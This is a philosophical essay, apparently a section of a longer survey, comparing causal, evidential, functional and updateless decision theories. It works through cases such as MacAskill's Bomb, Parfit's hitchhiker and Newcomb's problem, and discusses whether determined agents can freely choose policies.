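Another defense of CDT blames the agent's circumstances. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discuss Satan's Apple, in which Eve is offered an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She may eat as many as she likes, but she will lose Eden if she eats infinitely many. Whatever she does with the other pieces, eating one more can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each piece is worth eating. If Eve could bind herself, she would stop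 after some large number. The three philosophers argue that a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if the rule leads to it only for agents who can't bind themselves.

If they are right, the hitchhiker's death doesn't count against CDT either, because she would gladly have bound herself to pay. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham shows that their principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and argues that we should reject it. Barnett reports that Meacham considers it a regrettable feature of a theory that its followers act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act. This motivates Meacham's cohesive theory.

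The disagreement depends on what we count as a missing ability. If nobody can stick to a plan without external help, the hitchhiker is unlucky to lack that help. But if a rational person can simply do what she planned, the hitchhiker needs help only because she follows CDT, and it is odd to defend CDT by pointing to a need that CDT creates.

Schwarz offers a third way to protect agents from these losses without calling the losing act rational, which is to change what they care about. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather expose a blackmailer than pay him. A hitchhiker who would mind the guilt of cheating the driver more than losing $1,000 will pay under ordinary CDT. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares about others. This is a sensible design, and it may be how people came to keep promises. But for an agent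 with those values, paying the driver is no longer the worse act, so the proposal doesn't address the original question.

Schwarz argues against following the policy in a case of blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and she knows that nothing similar will happen again. Under FDT she should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Followers of CDT do better if we compare people who face the same demand, while followers of FDT may do better if we also count how often each kind of person faces one.

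### MacAskill's Bomb

William MacAskill designed the most extreme case of this kind for *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it, she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent to forecast her choice, and put a bomb in Left only if the forecast was Right. The predictor's error rate is 1 in 10²⁴. She left a note saying that she forecast Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her choices again.

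Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should pay the $100. MacAskill says that under FDT she should take Left, even though she knows it will kill her. If her decision function had output "Left", the simulation would also have chosen Left, and there would almost certainly have been no bomb.

This depends on what the predictor forecast, which the story doesn't specify. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the simulated agent may have seen either an empty Left box or one with a bomb in it.

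- If the simulated agent saw an empty box, the forecast depends on what the real agent would do without a bomb. She would of course take Left, so the bomb is there because of a very rare mistake. What she does on seeing a bomb had no influence on the forecast, and she should take Right under UDT as well.
- If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the forecast depends on how the real agent responds to one. This is the version in which her policy matters.

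Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, removes the ambiguity by rewriting the story so that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left. He needn't simulate her to do this. We can now compare the two policies, using MacAskill's $100 fee. Let L be how bad burning to death would be for her, in dollars.

| On seeing a bomb | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | Expected loss |
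|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, so she takes Left safely for free | Bomb, so she burns to death | L ÷ 10²⁴ |
| Take Right | Bomb, so she pays $100 | No bomb, so she takes Left safely for free | Just under $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy only if L is less than about $10²⁶. If she regards burning to death as no worse than losing a trillion dollars, the expected cost of that policy is at most a trillionth of a dollar. If no amount of money could compensate for even the smallest chance of such a death, taking Right is the better policy, and she should take Right according to both UDT and CDT.

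One commenter suspects that the bomb case seems so compelling because people are bad at thinking about tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes. People who drive across town to save $100 accept a far greater risk of a horrible death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and the policy of taking Right costs $99. An agent who sees the fine in Left still has to choose between paying $100 and paying $1,000. Taking Left no longer seems insane, but it still seems like a mistake to many people, so the horror of the bomb can't be the whole explanation.

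The agent's confidence in the story matters much more than the error rate. Suppose she initially thinks there is a one in a million chance that somebody would put a bomb in Left regardless of what she was going to do. The policy of taking Left is then better only if L is less than about $100 million. If L is a trillion dollars, that policy has an expected cost of a million dollars, and under UDT she should take Right. Schmied agrees that anyone in this situation in real life should question her assumptions. People may be unable to set such doubts aside when they imagine the case, and their reluctance to take Left would then be reasonable under any decision theory.

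### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill argues that Bomb shows FDT violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. When an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. She has nothing to average over, so she doesn't need a theory of expected utility. MacAskill thinks every plausible decision theory should respect this principle. He says a similar principle could be stated for near-certainty if someone objects that nobody is ever completely certain of such things.

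Abram Demski defends UDT by arguing that, under the problem's prior probabilities, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better than someone who would take Right. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who loses an excellent bet and then says making it was irrational.

The comparison shows that a bad result doesn't make a policy bad. But the gambler has already lost his money, whereas the agent can still take Right and live. The two cases would be alike only if the gambler could take back his stake after seeing the result. Demski's side can answer that nobody would offer good odds to a gambler who would do that. This explains why it is valuable to be someone who doesn't take back stakes, but it doesn't show that a gambler who has lost, and could safely take back his stake, would be irrational to do so.

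Another commenter's example is closer to what is needed. A good predictor bets $2 against an agent's $1 on a fair coin. The loser may refuse to pay, and the predictor will pay only if he predicts that the agent would have paid had she lost. A policy of paying earns the agent 50 cents on average, while refusing earns nothing. Once she has lost, she knows all the payoffs, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep her dollar. Anyone known to follow the principle therefore can't make profitable bets of this kind, or any other promise that relies on her keeping her word at a loss.

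Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out paying the driver in Parfit's case. Once the agent has reached the city, she is certain that she is safe and that paying will cost her $1,000. Several commenters think this is a good reason to reject the principle. MacAskill can be consistent by saying that it is right to be the kind of person who pays, although paying is the wrong act. But someone who finds it obvious that the hitchhiker's payment is rational can't also use Guaranteed Payoffs against FDT. They need a narrower principle, such as Gauthier's test, under which paying the driver is rational but taking Left is not.

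A defender of FDT might also deny that the agent in MacAskill's original story is certain about her situation, since she may be a conscious simulation, as in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem. If she is, choosing Left prevents the real person from facing a bomb. This can justify taking Left if she cares about the real person as much as about herself.

A selfish agent would reason differently. If she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so neither choice benefits her. If she is the real person, Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right. The commenter who gives this argument adds that UDT can't represent her kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and not to histories with a marker for "me". Another commenter replies that even she would have committed to Left before opening her eyes. She can answer that she made no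 such commitment, which was the original point of dispute. Schmied's version avoids the complication because the predictor doesn't need a simulation.

### Greaves' Gym

Yudkowsky and Soares reason that if it would have been rational to precommit, it is rational to act as though one had. Barnett shows that this inference can be a mistake even for someone who approves of choosing policies. Barnett's example is the gym membership with the forgotten registration, called *Greaves' Gym* because it builds on a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

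Joining is worth $100p − $50, where p is the probability that the agent registered last year and so gets the discount. An agent who acted as though she had followed the best plan would join even if p were 0.1, and would lose $40 in expectation.

Her mistake would be to confuse what she ought to have done with what she did. The discount depends on whether she registered, and joining now has no connection with that, but the hitchhiker's rescue depends on a forecast of the act she is considering. Before an agent acts as though she had precommitted, she should therefore ask how the precommitment would have helped. If it would have helped because somebody forecast her later act, she may get the same benefit by being predictable. But if the benefit came from a separate step, such as registering for a discount, she gets nothing by pretending to have taken it.

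Many ordinary cases combine the two. Suppose the driver in Parfit's case can't read faces and rescues only people who sign a contract. An agent who reaches the city some other way, without signing anything, has no reason to look for the driver and hand over $1,000.

### A theory of commitment

Schmied proposes to stop arguing about whether the losing act is rational. Since it would often be useful to have committed oneself beforehand, he suggests making one general commitment now, always to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has made this *great commitment*, as he calls it, will pay the driver, refuse the blackmailer and take Left in Bomb. According to Schmied, this gives the same practical advice as FDT without any claim about influencing the past. Which choices are rational remains a question for decision theory, and how we should force our future selves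 to be irrational becomes the subject of a separate *commitment theory*.

Schmied gives up the claim that the act is rational but keeps the claims about adopting the policy and being disposed to follow it. This is close to Parfit's position, with a resolution in place of the drug. It also makes Bomb less embarrassing for the view, because we can at least imagine the person Schmied describes, who is terrified and longs to take the other box but feels unable to betray an earlier self. Schmied compares the great commitment to telling oneself at night to get up early. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep it with a bomb in front of them.

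This isn't Schmied's final view. He thinks the metaphysical questions return in the end, and he recommends the idea mainly as a way for the two camps to understand each other. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, objects in a comment that the idea concedes too much. Dai would rather look for an account of rationality under which an agent always does what is rational than accept that she should make herself irrational. Schmied replies that one could also speak of two aspects of rationality, one for decisions and one for commitments.

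He calls the great commitment "tautologically" good, since it must be good to commit to whatever it would be good to commit to. That is true of each particular commitment once the agent knows what it is, but it doesn't follow that she should commit to whatever fits that description before she knows what does. In Greaves' Gym, an agent who applied the description carelessly would join at a loss, and someone who was wrong about a predictor could die without gaining anything.

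When several people are involved, the description may fit more than one commitment. A commenter jokes about having just committed to demanding $9 in an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. It would be good for the responder to have committed to rejecting anything below $9, provided that the proposer knew this and had made no commitment. It would be equally good for the proposer to have committed to offering no more than $1, but if both have made these commitments, they get nothing.

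The proposal is weakest when the forecast came before the commitment. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor filled the boxes on Monday and a follower of CDT considers making the great commitment on Tuesday. She calculates that a commitment covering Monday's forecast will cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, because the million is either already in the box or not. A commitment covering only later forecasts has all the benefits without that cost, so she should choose the limited version.

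Schmied answers that this hardly matters for human beings. To exploit the gap, someone would need to have predicted a person's earlier self accurately enough to tell whether she would make the great commitment or become a follower of FDT, and he thinks nobody has done that. His claim is reasonable for most people, but it would be less reasonable for a program whose original source code others had kept.

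It doesn't help with Bomb, where the predictor is long dead. If the agent made her commitment before the forecast, it may have saved her from ever seeing a bomb, and she can at least say that it was a good commitment to make, even if it turns out badly here. If she made it afterwards, it had no effect on what is in the box and can only make her take Left if there is a bomb there. She can still interpret the great commitment as covering whatever it would have been good to commit to before the forecast. But to justify that scope, she has to treat the old forecast as depending on what she decides now, which is the claim about the past that Schmied hoped to avoid.

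## Whether an agent with determined decisions is free to choose a policy

Advising an agent to follow a policy makes sense only if the agent can choose one. The trading program's code and inputs fix what it does, and if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fix what people do too. Some objections based on decisions being fixed in this way would undermine every decision theory if they succeeded, while others apply only to theories in which an agent chooses a policy.

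### Deliberating about a settled output

*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people are automatons and that what feels like choosing is really learning which possible world is the actual one. It compares people to passengers with a steering wheel that isn't attached to anything. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem has only two possible worlds. In one, the agent takes one box and gets a million dollars, and in the other she takes both and gets a thousand. If deciding only tells her which of these worlds she lives in, it seems pointless to ask what she should choose.

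This picture is incomplete. Suppose a chess program is comparing three moves. It scores each one in pawns, counting a queen as nine, and then computes the opponent's best reply.

| Move | Score before the reply | Score after the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn | +1 | −8 (loses the queen) |
| Castle | 0 | 0 |
| Retreat a knight | 0 | −1 (loses a pawn) |

The chess program's code and the position determine in advance that it will castle, but they do so through its comparison of castling with taking a pawn. The program plays well partly because it evaluates moves it never makes. If a programmer removed the step that examines the opponent's replies, it would take the pawn and lose its queen.

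In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher calls a system like this a choice machine. He contrasts it with a situation-action machine, which follows stored rules without considering what would happen if it acted differently. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) combines the two, because it compares policies and then looks up an act in the best one.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, applies the same reasoning to people. An algorithm of this kind must work out the consequences of many different outputs to produce its own. In the comments, he adds that "determined is not the same as predetermined", since the factors he considers determine his choice through his considering them. One commenter objected that a deliberating person might be like a child who thinks she is playing a video game that is really running by itself. Another replied that the child's actions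 don't affect the game, whereas what happens in a person's brain usually causes what their body does.

Telling people that their decisions are determined is consistent with telling them to decide carefully if hearing the advice helps make them careful, though a third commenter found the two contradictory. A student who concludes from determinism that she needn't study has only a 20% chance of passing her exam, partly because she drew that conclusion. The LessWrong post unintentionally makes the same point. It claims that listing the possible worlds leads to better decisions, and acknowledges that this is ironic. If somebody takes one box because she has read the list, reading it helped determine which world is actual.

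The defense fails if deliberation merely accompanies a choice that something else produces. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues detected preparatory brain activity before people reported any intention to move. The philosopher List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, replies that the participants could still call off the movement after this activity had begun. He also thinks conscious intentions matter more in actions that need planning than in the simple movements Libet studied. Choosing a policy needs planning, so the experiment is weak evidence that deliberating about a policy has no effect on the choice.

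The objection that deliberation is pointless therefore fails whenever deliberation affects what the agent does. If it succeeded, it would count equally against causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), which also require an agent to compare acts she won't perform.

### Acts that the past and the laws exclude

Even if deliberation settles what an agent does, she may have had no alternative. In his Consequence Argument, Peter van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, nobody can ever act differently, because that would require the ability to change the distant past or break a law of nature, and nobody can do either.

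Lewis's *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) distinguishes two meanings of "able to break a law." Suppose determinism is true and a student doesn't study.

- In the weak sense, she is able to break a law if she is able to do something such that, if she did it, some event would have broken a law.
- In the strong sense, she is able to break a law if she is able to do something that would itself break a law or would cause an event that did.

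Lewis thinks a student who didn't study had the weak ability to break a law of nature, but not the strong one. If she had studied, a small miracle would have occurred in her brain shortly beforehand. Opening a book would not itself have violated a law, and it would not have caused the earlier miracle. Throwing a stone faster than light would require the strong ability, because the throw itself would violate a law. The Consequence Argument relies on both senses of ability. People obviously lack only the strong ability, which they don't need in order to act differently.

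Pruss (2010) points out in *Lewis on what we can do* that Lewis has to reject the tempting principle that if someone can do A, and B would be the case if she did, then she can make B happen. The principle is too strong as it stands, because someone can whistle, and the sun would still have risen this morning if she did, but she can't make it have risen. A defender could restrict the principle to results that wouldn't otherwise have come about. Lewis has to reject that version too, and this rejection is harder to accept.

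In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee agrees with Lewis that acting freely in a deterministic world doesn't require the ability to perform miracles. But she argues that his own view of laws leaves him unable to rule out this ability. For Lewis, the laws are regularities in the best overall summary of what happens, so it isn't clear how they could limit what anyone is able to do. Beebee thinks the remedy is a broadly conditional account of abilities. On a simple version, a person is able to do whatever she would do if she tried. A student would study if she tried, but nobody would throw a stone faster than light however hard they tried.

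Simple conditional accounts have a well-known difficulty, which Keith Lehrer illustrated with a man who has a pathological horror of red sweets. If he chose to take one, he would take it, but his horror prevents him from choosing to. He seems unable to take one, although the conditional is true. Another objection concerns opportunity rather than ability. A pianist with no piano nearby still has the ability to play but lacks the opportunity. *Breakin' the Law* argues that determinism takes away people's opportunities to act differently, and claims that replies like Lewis's don't answer this argument.

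Lewis's distinction exposes a gap in the Consequence Argument, though it leaves the nature of ability unexplained. It also gives one-boxers little support. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent who will in fact take both boxes has a weak ability over the money, meaning that she could have done something such that, if she had done it, the million would have been there. Two-boxers think only a strong ability over the money would give her a reason to take one box. Lewis denied her even the weak ability, because on his account of counterfactuals the contents of the box would have been the same whatever she did.

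### Possibilities at the level of agents

List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, requires three things for free will: acting on intentions, having real alternatives (not just alternatives in a weak or conditional sense of "could"), and controlling one's actions through one's mental states. He argues that decision theory assumes agents have such alternatives. A decision tree has several branches at each point of choice, and the theory identifies some of them as rational. If only one branch were possible, the theory could at most identify which apparent option was the real one. It might also recommend the impossible, since an agent who is going to choose irrationally couldn't do what it recommends.

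List thinks descriptive research would suffer too. An economist might observe that someone picks an apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, but picks the banana when there is no apple. The economist can record these choices because it is clear which fruits are on offer. If the alternatives were only options the person falsely believed she had, the economist would first have to find out what she believed.

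These arguments don't obviously fit with determinism. List reconciles the two by separating physical descriptions of a person from descriptions of her as an agent with beliefs and goals. Many different arrangements of atoms can correspond to the same beliefs and goals. In a simplified case, there might be just two such arrangements.

| Exact physical state | Description as an agent | What happens next |
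|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Wants money, is considering whether to pay | Pays |
| State 2 | Wants money, is considering whether to pay | Refuses |

Each physical state has only one possible future, but the description of the agent is compatible with both acts. List calls this openness *agential indeterminism*. He argues that if the best explanations of human behavior require alternatives, we have the same kind of reason to believe in those alternatives as in gravity. A skeptic will object that the person is really in one state or the other, so only one act was ever possible. List thinks this objection uses the wrong level of description. Unemployment is not a concept in quantum mechanics, but nobody concludes from this that unemployment is unreal.

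List's account fits people better than it fits the agents in this debate. A decision function turns beliefs, goals and inputs into an act, so two physical states that agree on all three must produce the same act. The table therefore can't describe an agent who computes such a function on hardware that never fails. Her description as an agent already determines what she does, so she lacks the openness List hoped to find at that level.

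List could reply that irrational acts remain possible. He doesn't drink alcohol, so anyone who knows him can predict that he won't order it, but he still could. This reply is plausible for a person, who sometimes acts against her own judgement, but the trading program could act irrationally only if its hardware failed.

### Is free will a necessary illusion?

The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom List quotes, draws a different conclusion from predictability. A rational agent has to consider possible worlds that differ in what she chooses, but she also has to learn from experience, including about herself. Gilboa knows that he will prefer coffee to tea and that he won't jump out of the window. He concludes that agents often have to treat some worlds as possible even though they know them to be impossible. In his view, free will is an illusion that requires people to set aside what they know about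 themselves, but rational choice would be impossible without it.

List's answer distinguishes two kinds of prediction. Astronomers predict an eclipse from laws under which the moon couldn't move any other way. People predict that a friend will come for coffee because they know she has a reason to, but this doesn't imply that she couldn't stay home. Likewise, Gilboa may know that he won't jump, but it doesn't follow that he can't.

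That is a good answer to the alleged contradiction, but it doesn't show that agents have the robust alternatives List wants, because the same forecast can be of both kinds. The researcher who reads the trading program's code can describe the program as weighing losses or as executing instructions, and will make the same forecast either way.

On a more modest account, an act is an option if the agent hasn't yet ruled it out. This account avoids the illusion and also works for deterministic programs. While the chess program is calculating, it hasn't determined whether it will castle, but it needn't represent all three moves as compatible with its code and the position. In the same way, a person can believe that the past and the laws allow only one act without knowing which one it is, so she needn't hold a false belief to have options.

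To deliberate about an option, an agent needs slightly more than not having ruled it out. Van Inwagen imagines someone in a room with two doors who knows that one is locked but has no idea which. He can't seriously deliberate about which door to leave by, although he hasn't ruled out either. Derk Pereboom, who doubts that people have free will, deals with this case by requiring that a deliberating agent also believe that if she judged an act to be best, she would normally do it as a result. The man doesn't believe this about both doors. The trading program meets the condition for both paying and refusing.

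An agent with options in this sense can use any of the decision theories, whether or not determinism is true. The account doesn't establish that she is free in the sense that matters for blame or punishment, but a theory of rational choice doesn't need that kind of freedom. The account is weakest when an agent becomes certain of her decision too early. If she is sure that she will take the $5, the $10 is no longer an option, so she takes the $5 because she was certain she would.

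### Levi's thesis

Isaac Levi proposed to rule this out by arguing that an agent who is deliberating can't assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. His view became known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction."

One argument for the thesis treats probabilities as betting odds. Suppose a bookmaker offers the student a ticket that pays $100 if she studies. She can guarantee a win by studying, so the price she is willing to pay reflects how much she dislikes studying, not how likely she thought she was to study. James Joyce replied that this way of measuring belief is faulty, and that the student can still have a degree of belief about whether she will study, just as water still has a temperature when a heated thermometer misreads it.

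Levi used the thesis against CDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets up Newcomb's problem with a 90% chance that the million is there if the agent takes one box and a 10% chance if she takes both. Her overall probability for the million is then

P(million) = 0.9 × P(one box) + 0.1 × P(both boxes) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(one box)

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks the million is 90% likely to be there if she takes one box and 10% likely if she takes both. If she also thinks it is 50% likely to be there overall, she is committed to a 50% chance that she will take one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she uses the overall probability to calculate expected utilities, so she seems to need the self-prediction that Levi forbids. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she needs only the 90% and the 10%. Joyce answered that CDT doesn't force anyone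 to make such predictions. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever the overall probability is, so she can leave it unspecified.

EDT may also have trouble with acts that an agent is certain not to perform. The usual definition of a probability conditional on an act divides by the act's probability, which is zero in this case. Barnett notes that followers of EDT dismiss such acts by convention. Levi would have to treat the conditional probabilities as basic rather than define them by division.

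Some philosophers have built models of deliberation in which self-prediction does most of the work. Huttegger describes one by Brian Skyrms. The agent starts with a probability q that she will take both boxes, and repeatedly shifts it towards whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. As she becomes surer of her choice, the act gives her less new evidence about the money. Let d be the difference that taking one box rather than two makes to the probability of the million. One-boxing then looks better by

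$1,000,000 × d − $1,000

Suppose d = 3.2q(1 − q), which is 0.8 when the agent is undecided and falls to zero as she becomes certain. If she starts undecided, she moves towards one-boxing until d is 0.001. By then q is about 0.0003, and both acts look equally good to her. If she starts almost certain that she will take both boxes, with q above about 0.9997, she ends up taking both. Huttegger develops other models in which an agent following EDT ends up agreeing with CDT. He finds that the two theories conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices.

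The models are coherent, although a supporter of Levi could say that this agent is watching herself drift towards an act instead of choosing one. People deciding what to do can also be confident that they won't jump out of the window. Levi's thesis therefore seems too strong as a claim about what agents can believe, but it is more plausible as advice not to treat a forecast of one's own choice as a reason for making it.

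An agent can choose a policy by her prior without predicting her own choices, because the calculation assigns probabilities only to things the policy doesn't influence, such as how a coin lands. Levi's thesis would therefore not be a problem for UDT in this form, but it would be for versions of FDT in which the agent assigns probabilities to her own outputs.

### Choosing one entry or a whole policy

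Someone can accept that agents choose their acts and still deny that they choose their policies. Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, admits that she would like to be the kind of person who refuses the $1,000, like her friend Irene. Irene thinks this concedes the argument. Joyce replies that Rachel only wishes she had Irene's options and doesn't approve of Irene's choice. By Monday, Rachel can accept or refuse the money, but she can't choose what kind of person the psychologist examined on Friday.

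An agent doesn't choose her decision function with another function, since she would then need a further function to choose that one, and so on. She runs the function she has, and a policy can be part of what it produces. She didn't choose the make-up that produces her policy, but she didn't choose the make-up that produces her acts either. List calls control over the entire history of one's preferences "ultimate freedom" and sets it aside as unrealistic. If choosing required that kind of control, agents wouldn't choose acts any more than they choose policies.

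Barnett's theory suggests a reply to Joyce's version. On this theory, an agent's policy for a decision problem is just the fact that the agent does a particular act in that problem. If Rachel refuses the $1,000, then refusing was her policy, and she doesn't need to change anything else about herself. So if she can refuse, she can do something that would mean she had the refusing policy all along.

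This is again Lewis's weak kind of ability. Joyce can accept that refusing would reveal a different policy but deny that Rachel controls what her policy was on Friday. On Barnett's view, Rachel's control does extend to the physical basis of her policy, such as a program's original source code. Joyce defines the states in a decision problem as matters outside the agent's control, but Barnett observes that decision theories disagree about how far control extends, so the definition can't decide between them.

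The reply works best when only one entry in the policy matters, as in the original Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has a choice only if the coin lands tails, and the predictor forecasts that choice. Other problems depend on several entries. For example, in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, a perfect predictor supplies the million only if the agent would take one box whatever she saw.

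| If she sees the million | If she doesn't see it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |

An agent who would take both boxes if she found no million gets $1,000, whatever she would do if she saw the million. Choosing well for one situation doesn't determine her choice for the other, because no rule of logic connects the two. The copies who each saw a number and had to pick different letters from each other faced the same difficulty.

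The way an agent works can connect the entries in her policy. If she compares complete policies by the same method in every situation, she does the same calculation each time, and its result settles all the entries. A program can be designed this way, but a person who decides to pay the driver in Parfit's case may have settled very little about what she would do in Newcomb's problem.

The objection is therefore strongest against Meacham's cohesive theory, in which an agent chooses a strategy for every problem she could face. It is much weaker against Barnett's theory, in which policies differ only if they disagree about the present decision. It doesn't affect CDT or EDT in their usual forms, because an agent who follows them chooses only her act.

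### The freedom to reconsider

Even an agent who can choose a whole policy might resent having to choose it from an earlier point of view. The coin has landed tails, she knows she will never get the $10,000, and it seems to her that her earlier self, who no longer exists, is telling her to hand over $100.

This would be a fair description if she had signed a contract. Suppose the prize was only $50, and she misplaced a decimal point when she first did the sum. A policy of paying is really worth 0.5 × $50 − 0.5 × $100 = −$25. The contract would still bind her, and someone who had resolved firmly enough to pay might still do so. Under UDT, she repeats the calculation, notices the mistake and keeps her money. She does this calculation now, using her earlier probabilities, so she needn't have made any decision in the past.

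The predictor doesn't need to take away her freedom to refuse, either. He is interested in what she will do, not in what she could do. If there is a probability e that she would reconsider and refuse, and he pays the prize only when he foresees that she wouldn't, her policy is worth

(1 − e) × $4,950

Each percentage point of unreliability costs her $49.50 on average, but being able to refuse costs her nothing if she never does. An agent who predictably pays because she thinks she should could still refuse, just as List at the bar could order a whisky but won't.

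This answers the complaint only for an agent who still accepts the earlier standpoint after thinking it over. She can also judge the choice by what she now knows, and by that judgement she should refuse. If she finds the second judgement more convincing, following the policy really would mean submitting to her past self. After reconsidering freely, an agent who accepts CDT can refuse and one who accepts UDT can pay.

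Michael Bratman's work on intention offers a test that gives more weight to the present. Roughly, someone should stick to a plan despite temptation if she will later be glad she did, but not if she will regret it. A man who plans to stop at one glass of wine, and does, will be glad the next morning. The winner of Kavka's million would regret drinking the toxin, since she would have had the money anyway. The test therefore supports ordinary willpower, but not an act that leaves the agent worse off both now and later.

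An updateless agent gives up some freedom to learn. When an entry in her policy matters only in situations where she makes the corresponding observation, she uses evidence just as an agent who updates would, because the relative probabilities of those situations are the same for both. But when an entry also affects situations she isn't in, as paying on tails affects what happens on heads, she must keep her original weights. If she gave heads a prior probability of 50%, paying is worth $4,950 by those weights. If she now thinks that 0.1% would have been a reasonable prior, paying is worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90 by that prior, but she can't switch to it.

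She may use the new figure if it corrects a mistake in her earlier reasoning, but she has to ignore anything she has learned since. Correcting a mistake is hard to tell apart from learning something new when the new information is mathematical, such as a digit of pi. This problem affects UDT and Meacham's theory, and partly Barnett's. Agents who follow CDT or EDT don't face it, and neither do the policy-evidential agents of Everitt and colleagues, because they all update on what they have seen.
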